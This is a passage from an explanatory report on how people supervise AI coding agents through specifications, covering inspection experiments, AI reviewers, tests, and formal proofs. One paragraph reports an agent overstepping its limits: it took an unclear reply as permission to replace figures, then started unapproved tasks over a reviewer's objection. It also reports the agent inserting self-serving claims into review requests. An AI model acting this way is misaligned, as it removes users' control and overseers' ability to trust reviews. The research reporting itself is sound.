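Planted omissions may also be easier to find than real ones. The costume shop document uses the word "invoice", so a reader can notice that nobody defined it. If only the legal department knows about a new retention rule, nothing in the document shows a reader that the rule is missing.

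### Reading with an AI assistant

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested whether a language model helps people find more defects. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering students in Florence inspected the requirements documents for two video games, Arkanoid (40 requirements, 21 of them with a problem) and Snake (39 requirements, 19 with a problem). Half of the students could use ChatGPT for the first document but not for the second, a week later. The other half did the reverse. This crossover design let the researchers compare each student's work with and without the tool.

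The students were looking for requirements *smells*, which are signs of possible trouble in the text, such as vague pronouns, subjective words like "user-friendly" or two numbers that contradict each other. For each type of smell, the researchers calculated a score called F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of the smells that the student found and P is the share of the student's reports that were right. Somebody who finds 12 of 20 smells and also reports 8 harmless sentences has an R and a P of 60%, and so an F1 of 60%.

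The average F1 was about 8 points lower with ChatGPT than without it, and the students took about as long either way. Once they had correctly found a smell, they were equally good at judging whether it was harmful with or without the tool.

The students may have left part of the reading to ChatGPT instead of going through the requirements carefully. Broccia and colleagues consider this plausible, but they did not observe how the students worked. A lower F1 could also mean that students accepted false alarms from ChatGPT, since both missed smells and false alarms lower the score.

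After adjustment for the effect of using ChatGPT, scores rose in the second session by about 12 points for the group that had started without it and about 7 points for the group that had started with it. Broccia and colleagues conclude that beginners who start with the tool may learn less. Everyone read Arkanoid first and Snake second, so part of the improvement could be because Snake was easier. That would not explain the difference between the groups, but each group had only 17 members.

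The main result has several limitations. The 95% credibility intervals, which are the ranges of plausible values for each average, overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller than 8 points. The students were beginners, and they used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Most of the smells concerned wording. Even the harmless sentence "The snake must not collide with any side of the board" counted as a smell, because it is phrased negatively. The list did not include missing requirements, which cause more trouble than most awkward sentences, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether an assistant helps people notice omissions.

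Earlier studies had language models inspect requirements alone. Broccia and colleagues summarise several of them, and the results are mixed. Mahbub and colleagues found GPT-4 better at identifying incomplete requirements than inconsistent or ambiguous ones, but concluded that it could not replace human analysts without further guidance because it reasoned poorly about the specific field. Bashir and colleagues found that a model classified ambiguous industrial requirements about 20% better on average when the prompt included ten examples. Seifert and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the task from an earlier inspection experiment with people. The model found some of the defects, but the researchers had to change the materials and instructions so much that they advise caution in comparing it with the human readers.

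These studies are consistent with the one in Florence. A model can be useful on its own and still make a person's reading worse, if the person stops looking once the model has answered. Newer models will find more defects, and a beginner who copies their answers may then score higher than one who works alone. But in supervision, people contribute mainly what the model cannot know, such as the company's unwritten rules, and they contribute less of this if they read less carefully. Broccia and colleagues suggest that people use the model after their own inspection, not during it. This adds only minutes and leaves two separate lists of defects to compare.

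### How people read specifications in practice

Few people who use coding agents hold anything like a formal inspection. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of specifications or delegated the reading to agents, for example by asking a different model to look for gaps. Some tool builders and a few tool users read every specification in full. They typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together, so the habit may depend more on the workplace than on the person.

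Reading only part of a specification can be sensible. One interviewee pointed out that the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria express what people want, while the rest is there for the agent. Agarwal and colleagues used an AI model to classify a sample of public specifications and estimated that 77.6% contain details of how to build the software. A supervisor who has no opinion about function names loses little by skipping them. Most participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not mention verification as a problem, although this is only an association in a small group.

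An omission, however, isn't in any particular part of the specification. Someone who reads only the acceptance criteria will see only those the agent included. Agarwal and colleagues warn that delegating the whole review to an agent removes the one point at which a person decides what the system should do.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked in public code for evidence that people read specifications. From SpecMine, their corpus of 470,795 specification files, they selected 266 active and popular repositories (shared project folders that keep a history of changes). Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author. When someone proposes a change to a file, people can comment on individual lines. Bots wrote 68.5% of such comments on specifications.

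These figures are weak evidence that hardly anyone else reads the specifications. In the same sample, 81.5% of the files had only one recorded change, and a file saved once will normally have one author. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, moves a specification to an archive folder when the work is complete, and the researchers' count then loses the earlier changes. The main problem is that a public record of changes does not show who read a file. A colleague may have read it all and approved it in a meeting, or had nothing to add. Even a comment does not show how much of the file the commenter read.

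The inspection experiments give a rough idea of how many defects a lone reader can find. Specifications in these repositories are typically 673 words long, about the length of the costume shop document, in which a team of three found 39% of the defects. In the better of the two NASA runs, individuals found between a quarter and a half of the defects. People who work with agents have some advantages over those readers, since they know what they want the software for, can ask the agent questions and usually see several drafts. One interviewee reads each draft asking "is that what I want?", which is a good way to find wrong statements. To find missing ones, a reader would do better to write down a few expected results or rules before opening the draft, and then check whether it covers them.

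### Estimating what readers have missed

Two separate lists of defects can also help people estimate how many defects remain, which a single list cannot do. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from the study of animal populations. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. If half of the fish in a second catch carry a mark, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

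For a specification, the first reader's list serves as the first catch. Suppose that Anna finds 12 defects and Ben, who has not seen her list, finds 10, and that six defects are on both lists. Ben found half of Anna's defects. If he also found half of all the others, his 10 defects are half of the total, so there are about 20. In general, the estimated total is

N ≈ n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m,

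where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of defects that the two readers found and m is the number on both lists. Here it is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together Anna and Ben found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that the readers work independently and that each is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the other finds it. The second assumption fails when some defects are easier to find than others, because both readers tend to find the easy ones. This increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimate too low.

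This estimate of the remaining defects can be far too low. In Kantorowitz and colleagues' model for fourth-year students, two teams inspecting a document with 100 defects would each find about 36, with about 22 in common. The formula would give a total of about 60. Since the teams would have found 50 different defects between them, they would conclude that 10 remain, when 50 do. The estimate leaves out any requirement that neither team could have thought of.

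If the readers influence each other, the estimate gets worse. Suppose that Ben reads an AI model's list of 12 defects first, agrees with all of them and adds none. The two lists are identical, so the formula gives 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which would mean that every defect had been found. Two copies of the same model would also make the estimate too low, since they are likely to overlook the same defects. The estimate can be too high when readers divide the work. If Anna looks for security problems and Ben looks for contradictions, their lists may have only two defects in common, and the estimate rises to 60 even though the specification has no more defects than before.

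Two people who read the whole document separately with the same instructions will therefore usually get too low an estimate of how many defects remain. If the estimate even so suggests a dozen, the specification isn't ready for approval. If it suggests none, the readers have probably found most of the defects that are easy to see, but this tells them little about the rules that neither of them knows.

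## Do tests and AI reviewers catch what the specification got wrong?

If no reader notices a wrong rule in the specification, the coding agent will probably implement it and write tests that require it. When the code passes those tests, the supervisor has very little evidence about whether the rule is right.

Suppose that one in five specifications for a feature like the invoice download contains a wrong rule, and that the agent's tests pass 95% of the time whether the rule is right or wrong. After they pass, the chance of a wrong rule is still one in five. Now suppose that someone in the accounts department, who has not read the specification, writes down a few expected results that would expose a wrong rule 70% of the time. If the software produces all of those results, the chance of a wrong rule falls to

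0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

The accounts department's examples are worth more than the agent's tests because their author knows something that the specification may have got wrong.

### Testers who followed the document

*Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (Mund, Femmer and colleagues, 2017) measured how errors in a specification carry over into tests. Forty-one students at the Technical University of Munich had 45 minutes to write system tests for three use cases from a real industrial specification, and they could not ask questions. For one use case, which described how a system imports data, some students received a version in which the researchers had inserted two errors.

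| Error | Intended rule | Rule in the flawed version | Noticed the error (%) | Wrote a correct test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | If the data is complete and valid, the system imports it | If the data is complete and valid, an error message appears | 80 | 47 |
| Subtle | A case handler approves the records and activates them | An algorithm checks whether the records are plausible, and they are then activated | 0 | 0 |

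Students who had the original version tested both rules correctly every time, so the wrong tests came from the errors in the text.

About a third of the students with the flawed version noticed the obvious error but did not write a correct test. They may have been unsure what the customer wanted. Several tried to ask questions at the start, and one wrote that she would have liked to ask the customer.

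The subtle error is more worrying for anyone who supervises through specifications. It replaces a human approval that the company wanted with an automatic plausibility check, which is a sensible thing for a system to have, so nothing in the specification looks wrong. Before the task, the researchers had briefed about half of the 41 students on the company's business processes, including the intended behaviour for both errors, and had answered their questions. None of the briefed students noticed the subtle error either. They did about as well as the others on the obvious one, with 50% writing a correct test compared with 44% of the unbriefed students.

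Judging by these percentages, only about six briefed students and nine others worked on the flawed version, so the experiment is weak evidence about briefings. Mund and colleagues also point out that a short talk cannot replace years in a job, and that the students' tests were generally rather poor. A case handler who approves records every day might well have objected. The experiment covered only two errors, neither of them an omission, though the researchers expect missing information to do at least as much harm.

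Negative wording affected the tests much less. The researchers also rewrote five requirements as negative sentences, such as "The system must not distinguish between lowercase and uppercase letters." Of the tests that covered these requirements, 93% were correct with the negative wording and 90% with the positive. Students left a requirement untested more often when it was negative (51% against 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

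### Agents that share a misreading

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also misread a correct specification and repeat the mistake in the tests, so the wrong code passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this to the common-mode failures that John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied in the 1980s. They had students independently write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

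Having a second agent write the tests can help if it does not pick up the first agent's interpretation of the specification from its code, tests or explanations. Two agents that run the same model may still misread a sentence in the same way because they learned from the same data. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether separate sessions are enough or the agents need different models. Neither arrangement corrects a wrong rule in the specification, because an independent agent that reads the rule correctly will test for the wrong behaviour, as the Munich students did.

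*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI reviewers. If a coding agent and a reviewer each overlook 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if they overlook the same errors, 20% do. Zietsman tested this on small Python functions with one planted error each, giving the reviewers the code but no specification. Claude found every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Zietsman then planted errors that break a particular industry's conventions and had four AI reviewers examine each function five times.

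| Planted error concerns | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
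| Order of diagnosis codes in medical records | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The fuel reserve function used the jet values for piston aircraft and the piston values for jets. In all five runs, Claude's output presented the swapped values as the official ones. Gemini's output gave the right values, so an AI reviewer from another company can help.

Zietsman also wrote scenarios, concrete examples that a computer can run as tests. They caught all five errors, which was almost inevitable because Zietsman knew where the errors were. The results for the AI reviewers are more informative, though five hand-picked errors are far too few to estimate how often reviewers fail. A reviewer can catch a broken convention if it has learned the convention, and newer models will probably have learned more of the published ones. But no model can have learned a billing rule that exists only in the invoice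 company's internal documents.

### Tests that find the same errors

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming contest problems, each with an average of 37 wrong programs that people had submitted, and had three open models write 50 tests for each problem. Many of the tests expected a wrong answer. The valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught every wrong program for fewer than 10% of the problems. On problems with official tests, the models' own programs did much better on the models' tests than on the official ones.

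Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because they tend to fail on the same programs. Ma and colleagues estimate how many independent tests a set of n similar tests is worth:

n<sub>eff</sub> ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how strongly the tests' results go together. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing an error, 50 independent tests would expose it 99.5% of the time. With ρ at 0.2, the 50 tests are worth fewer than five independent ones and expose the error about 39% of the time. Even an unlimited number would reach only about 41%.

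Ma and colleagues also found that the models' programming errors resemble one another, while people's errors vary widely. Tests written by a model were especially bad at catching human errors, but this weakness matters less when an agent has written the code. The bigger problem is that the models' programs so easily passed tests the models had written.

The researchers raised the detection rate to 90.6% by showing a model how people had solved each problem and what mistakes they had made. A team building new software has no such attempts to show a model. The models in this study are also old, and every contest problem came with a correct description. The results therefore measure how well generated tests find code that violates a specification, which should be easier than finding an error in the specification itself.

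### Reviewers that object too much

In some experiments, AI reviewers reject many correct programs, which blind spots shared with the coding agent would not explain on their own. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models short, correct programs and asked whether each met its written requirements. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o judged 52.4% of the programs correct when it gave only a verdict, and 11.0% when it also had to explain its verdict and repair any faults.

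A follow-up paper, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), added a faulty version of each program. The table shows the results on three public task sets for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the five models tested.

| Task set | Rejected correct code, verdict only (%) | Rejected correct code, with explanation and repair (%) | Accepted faulty code, verdict only (%) | Accepted faulty code, with explanation and repair (%) |
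|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 26.2 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| MBPP | 58.5 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| QuixBugs | 40.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Claude rarely accepted a faulty program, but it also rejected so many correct ones that its objections were not much use. A supervisor who receives a false alarm for half of all correct programs will soon stop reading the alarms. Better instructions can reduce the problem. When Jin and Chen had GPT-4o describe what was required and what the code did, then compare the two, it recognised 85.4% of the correct programs instead of 52.4%.

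Some of the false alarms may reveal a problem with the requirement. MBPP's task descriptions are often loose. One asks for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", and the reference program accepts "aa_bb" but not "aa_bb_cc". A reviewer could reasonably read the description as including both and reject the program. In 14.1% of the wrong rejections that Jin and Chen sorted by reason, the model had added a requirement that the text did not state. Rejecting a program on that basis is a mistake, but asking the user about the added requirement ("Should it also accept three sequences?") could expose an omission in the specification.

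AI reviewers can also be too lenient. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had certain properties, such as always terminating. Of their 1,217 wrong answers, 1,069 missed a violation and 148 reported one that did not exist. The most common mistake was failing to consider the unusual inputs that cause violations. A team therefore can't assume that its AI reviewer is too strict or too lenient without testing it on programs with known faults.

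### What newer models change

Today's reviewers are much stronger than those in most of these experiments and make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Neither study measured code review, and both predate the current models, so the trend may or may not have continued.

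*TestSuiteBench* (October 2026) reports that coding agents struggle to write strong sets of tests from a specification. When a generated test fails on a correct program, the benchmark's procedure checks whether the agent misread the specification or the specification was incomplete, ambiguous or misleading. Supervisors can ask the same question when tests fail in their own projects. If one agent writes the tests without seeing another agent's code, a failed test may point to a sentence in the specification that the two understood differently.

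A model can find its own errors, contrary to the strongest version of the shared-blind-spot argument. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes a large refactoring in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code and then compared it with the specification in 17 fresh sessions. These sessions led to 116 corrections before anyone ran the program, and its developer saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions of use. But one clean or nearly clean review was weak evidence that few errors remained. The model found only 2 things to correct in the fifth session, then 7, 8 and 13 in the next three. It found 10 in the fifteenth, and the work stopped after it found none in the sixteenth and seventeenth. This is one case, reported by the developer who sells the tool.

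A written specification also lets AI reviewers find errors they could not find from the code alone. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit of several programs that implement the same network protocol. Fifteen rules led to the errors it found, and the researchers judged afterwards that all 15 came from the specification and none could be inferred from the code. One program, for example, correctly calculated a value by a method that the specification had since replaced. But the audit also raised two false alarms because the protocol's team read an ambiguous passage differently.

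### Agents that audit the specification

Reviewers can examine the specification before any code exists. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied in November 2026, an AI reviewer checked each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. In 111 reports on 20 documents, it raised 75 objections that it considered serious enough to block the work. Of these, 35 concerned specifications, and all four specifications received at least one such objection on their first review. The other 40 concerned plans, task lists, records of earlier decisions and work logs. The reviewer examined specifications more often than any other type of document, so these numbers do not show that most defects begin in specifications.

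The objections to specifications cited four kinds of defect, sometimes more than one at a time.

| Defect in the specification | Times cited | Failure it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A technical claim that nobody had confirmed in a source | 15 | False domain assumption |
| An acceptance criterion that is a matter of opinion | 11 | Ambiguity |
| An earlier decision that the specification does not cover | 8 | Omission |
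| A decision that the specification makes on its own | 6 | Incorrect statement |

Reviewing the specification at this point is worthwhile because it can catch defects that later tests would inherit. The reviewer can even find omissions, because the workflow starts with an interview in which the user makes decisions and the agent writes them down. Comparing that record with the specification will show any recorded decision that the specification leaves out. If the user never mentioned a rule in the interview, both documents lack it, so the comparison won't reveal the omission.

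Nobody checked how many of the objections were justified. The reviewer was told that a clean report was the normal result, but only five of the 111 reports were clean. The reviewer was often not independent, because in 39 of 81 recorded review requests the agent in charge of the work had added its own remarks, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

That agent could also ignore the reviewer. In one project it took an unclear reply from the users as permission to replace a chapter's figures, and it added four tasks to an approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but within two minutes the agent edited them and started them without asking. The users later ordered it to undo the replacement. The software that runs the agents should make sure that this kind of objection reaches a person.

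Agents are particularly good at finding contradictions within a specification. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for software with machine-checked proofs, used agents to audit its formal specifications and confirmed 38 defects. Two statements contradicted each other, which human reviewers had missed. Anyone who compares two statements carefully enough can see that they contradict each other, but a consistent specification can still be wrong about what people need. After the refactored program was released, its developer changed one user interface decision, even though the software had met the specification.

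### Asking the user to judge examples

The research system TiCoder asks users to accept or reject AI-written tests. Their answers add information that is in neither the specification nor the model. Lahiri describes the 15 participants in TiCoder's user study as professional developers, but the original report, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), lists most of them as doctoral students.

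Each participant worked on three short tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written several faulty programs, and the participant had to find the correct program among five or conclude that there was none. In one task they had no help. In another they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and TiCoder removed the programs that conflicted with those judgments. In the remaining task they saw only the inputs of the two tests and typed the expected results themselves.

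| Help from TiCoder | Correct decisions (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 328 |
| User judges a complete test | 84 | 284 |
| User types the expected result | 64 | 254 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% is not, and neither are the differences in time. People seem to judge an example more reliably than they produce one. In one task, a function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who saw the complete test agreed with it, but half of those who had to type the answer wrote 3.

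People who write down expected results to check an agent will get some of them wrong. In TiCoder, a wrong answer from the user removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question. People who judge a finished example can also approve a wrong result. If the test had proposed 3 as the answer, some of the people who would have typed 3 might have accepted it. A safer procedure is to write the expected result first, then compare it with the agent's and reconsider any difference.

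The researchers also simulated a user who always answers correctly. On the MBPP tasks, one well-chosen yes-or-no question raised the share of GPT-4's programs that were correct from 67% to 82%, and four more questions raised it only to 84%. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes. Since most of the benefit came from the first question, the method is quick enough for everyday use on small functions. The study did not test it on whole applications.

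### Scenarios from people who have not read the specification

A scenario has the same advantage as the tests that readers write during an inspection, because its author has to settle details that the specification leaves open. For the invoice download, one might be:

*Given that Berg Ltd has not paid its invoice of last Tuesday, when Berg's bookkeeper signs in, then she can download that invoice.*

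This exposes an agent that took "past" to mean "paid".

Examples also help people say what they do not understand. In one of Fakhoury and colleagues' tasks, participants without examples had trouble even asking what the "maximum product" of an "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant. One managed it by inventing the list 1, 2, 4, 1 and asking whether the answer would be 1 times 2 times 4. A manager who approves a specification may be just as unsure about a sentence in it, and can also test their understanding by making up an example.

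If the coding agent writes the scenarios from the specification, they will repeat the specification's mistakes in a more concrete form. A person who has just read the specification may also repeat them, as the briefed students in Munich did even though they had heard the correct rule. So it seems better to ask people who know the work to write scenarios before they see the draft. In the Munich example, a case handler describing an ordinary day would probably have written "then I approve the records", and that scenario would have failed the automatic check. No experiment has yet compared scenarios written this way with an agent's tests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

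Past user complaints can also serve as an independent source of requirements. In an article published by O'Reilly, the developer of a code-checking tool describes how the tool found a bug in Gson, a widely used Java library from Google. The tool derived requirements from problems users had reported over several years. One requirement was that Gson should reject data in which the same name appears twice, but Gson accepted such data if the first value was empty. Thousands of tests had missed the bug, and Gson's maintainers accepted the fix. An agent can search old complaints, support emails and meeting notes for such requirements far faster than a person can.

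The same developer describes an app that Claude Code built to show when to leave home for the bus. The agent had chosen the wrong stop, so the app correctly predicted the arrival time of a bus going in the opposite direction. The developer discovered the mistake while standing in the street. A scenario that named the destination would have revealed it before the developer left home.

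## Do formal specifications and proofs close the gap?

Even a good scenario tests the software on only one case. A verifier, which is a program that checks proofs about code, can establish that code satisfies its specification for all possible inputs. Somebody has to write that specification in a logical language the verifier can process. Using such *formal specifications* used to take too much work for most software, largely because people had to write the proofs by hand. AI agents can now write many of the proofs, and the specifications too.

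### What a proof guarantees

A formal specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition limits the inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true of the result. Logicians write

{P} program {Q},

meaning that if P holds before the program runs, Q holds afterwards. From the code and the specification, the verifier derives a list of logical statements, called proof obligations, that together imply this. Automatic solvers prove most of them. A person or an AI model proves the rest step by step, and a proof checker examines each step.

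For the invoice company, P might be that a customer has signed in, and Q that every invoice the function returns belongs to that customer. A proof covers every customer and invoice number, not just the few that someone thought to test.

A proof therefore rules out code that violates the specification, as long as the verifier and everything else the proof relies on are correct. Formalising the specification also removes most ambiguity, because a formula has only one meaning. Someone who formalises "remove duplicates" has to decide whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or none. But if an agent makes that decision and chooses wrongly, the specification will be wrong, and the verifier will confirm that the code follows it.

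A proof is the strongest way to check that code conforms to its specification, but it is still only a conformance check, so the other failures remain, from missing rules to outdated ones. Some verifiers do restrict one kind of unwanted addition. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requires code to declare which existing data in memory it may change.

How useful a proof is depends on the precondition P and the postcondition Q. A 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions describes two specifications that every program satisfies. In one, the precondition is "false", so no input meets it and there is nothing to check. In the other, the postcondition is "true", so any output satisfies it. Few people would write either by accident, but they could easily write a milder version without noticing.

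### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Lahiri gives an example from a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, and expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". It has two conditions. No element may appear twice in the result, and for every x,

x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b),

where a and b are the two lists. In words, anything in the result must be in both lists.

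If a is [1,2,3] and b is [2,3,4], the correct result [2,3] meets both conditions, but so does the empty list. The arrow restricts only elements that are in the result, and an empty list has none. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass the proof for every input.

Replacing the one-way arrow with a two-way one repairs the specification:

x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b).

Now anything in both lists must also be in the result. Since 2 and 3 are in both, the empty list fails, and only [2,3] and [3,2] remain. The user has to decide whether the order matters.

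The faulty version omits the requirement that shared elements must appear, though everything it does state is true. The experts overlooked this omission in a two-line specification. An automated check found it, and across the whole evaluation the check also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

### Measuring a specification with examples

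The check uses tests, each of which consists of an input i and its correct output o. Lahiri defines two properties of a specification S relative to a set of tests:

- S is *sound* if it accepts the correct output o for the input i in every test.
- S is *complete* if it rejects every wrong output o′ made by altering a correct one.

An unsound specification is too strong, because it rules out correct programs. An incomplete one is too weak, because it lets wrong programs through. Some functions have several correct outputs, and an altered output may happen to be one of them, so Lahiri measures completeness as a fraction:

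completeness = altered outputs that S rejects / all altered outputs.

Here is how the two versions of the common-elements specification do on one test and four altered outputs.

| Output for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | One-way arrow | Two-way arrow |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,3,3] | Rejects | Rejects |

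Both versions are sound on this test, but the first scores 50% on completeness and the second scores 100%. The completeness scores depend on which alterations the test uses. If every alteration had added a wrong element, the faulty first version would also have scored 100%.

A team can test a specification this way before an agent implements it. For formulas that a computer can't evaluate directly, Lahiri has a verifier prove whether the specification accepts each output. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found that this took too much computation in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. They used property-based testing instead, trying many generated values on the specification as Kiro does on code. For each test, their system checks that the precondition allows the input, that the postcondition accepts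 the expected output, and that it accepts no other output. The system generates other outputs by swapping true and false, changing numbers slightly, and adding or deleting list elements.

In one example, a function must report whether a list was sorted and then rotated. A draft specification required that if the function returns "true", the list was sorted and then rotated. A function that always returns "false" satisfies this, for the same reason that the empty list satisfied GPT-4's specification. The search found the fault by trying "false" where the test expected "true".

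Feng and colleagues applied the method to the reference specifications in two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. It found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER within a day on a single laptop. When they also compared VERINA's specifications with newly generated ones, with help from an AI prover, the count for VERINA rose to 16.

| Benchmark | Specifications | Problems found | Postcondition too weak |
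|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 16 | 12 |
| CLEVER | 161 | 18 | 16 |

About one in ten of the benchmark specifications had a problem, although people had written or curated them for others to use as a standard. In more than four fifths of those cases, the postcondition was too weak. The benchmarks' developers acknowledged nearly all of the findings.

Only five of the 188 specifications that Feng and colleagues' own system generated were wrong or too strict, a lower rate than in the human-written benchmark. The problems were small and self-contained, most had one correct answer per input, and their descriptions supplied the relevant rules.

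The method also depends on its examples. Three of the five faulty specifications imposed limits that were wrong only in unusual cases, and none of the generated tests included such a case. If an agent writes both the specification and the examples from the same misunderstanding, both scores can be perfect.

### Proofs of very little

A report that an agent's code is "verified" doesn't show how much the proof covers. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier group's method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple Python tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had proved properties such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing about whether it returns the right answer.

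Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results rather than the earlier method, because that method had never asked for postconditions. They then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separately written specification. Of the programs that passed, 11.5% on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into another programming language. But a program can easily have a specification that is too weak. In the paper's example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any number that isn't negative, so a function that returns 0 for [5,3,7] counts as verified.

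Specifications for larger software can leave things out in another way. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attached formal specifications to 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects, then had Claude Opus 4.8 resolve them under different conditions. For conditions that involved a verification tool, the table shows the average over three tools.

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests (%) |
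|---|---|
| Only the report and the code | 85.0 |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own formal specification | 84.8 |
| The location of the necessary changes | 88.2 |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1 |

Giving the agent a correct formal specification helped it a great deal, more than telling it where to make the changes. Having it write its own specification didn't help at all. The correct specifications came from a process with access to the finished repair and its tests, which a team starting new work doesn't have.

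AI auditors passed only 56% of the specifications that the model had written from the report and the code alone. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was that a specification covered some of the functions that the report concerned but left out others. Only 3.9% let a buggy version of a covered function through. Altered outputs would not reveal most of the omissions, because they test only the functions that a specification covers, and the specifications described those well.

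Proofs caught errors that tests missed. For 26.8% of the 500 reports, the agent working without help produced a repair that passed every hidden test but behaved differently from the correct one on some other input. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent correct specifications in structured English, 97.8% of repairs passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% passed and also showed no difference from the correct repair in an audit. With formal specifications, 94.2% of repairs passed the tests and also had a matching program that the verifier accepted. The comparison may somewhat favour formal specifications, since the audit of the English group also counted differences in behaviour that the specification left open.

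### Can people judge formal specifications?

If agents write the formulas, someone still has to decide whether the formulas express what people want. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic (STL), which describes what must be true at which times. For example, a formula can require a robot to stay at least two squares away from an opponent for the first 20 seconds.

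Sixty-two adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag. For each specification, they had to say whether every plan that met it would win the game, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. They earned more money for correct answers.

On average, participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants usually approved the valid specifications, but they also usually approved those that allowed a loss, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

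Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to explain the poor results, because accuracy didn't differ significantly between specifications written as formulas, indented English and decision trees. Participants preferred the English.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. But people who did the exercises, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than people who did none, so the higher figure can't be attributed to the training.

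Writing formulas is also hard. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied linear temporal logic, a related language for statements such as "the door eventually opens". Students and researchers translated between English and formulas in both directions, and matched formulas with sequences of events. They made the most errors when turning English into formulas, and the researchers made similar mistakes to the students. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the matching data and found that these participants, too, had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

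Siu and colleagues summarise two earlier lines of work on Z, an older specification language. Students in a specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, but only 79% of logical implications, the one-way arrows discussed above. In experiments by Vinter and colleagues, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned familiar real-world things, as one about customers and invoices would.

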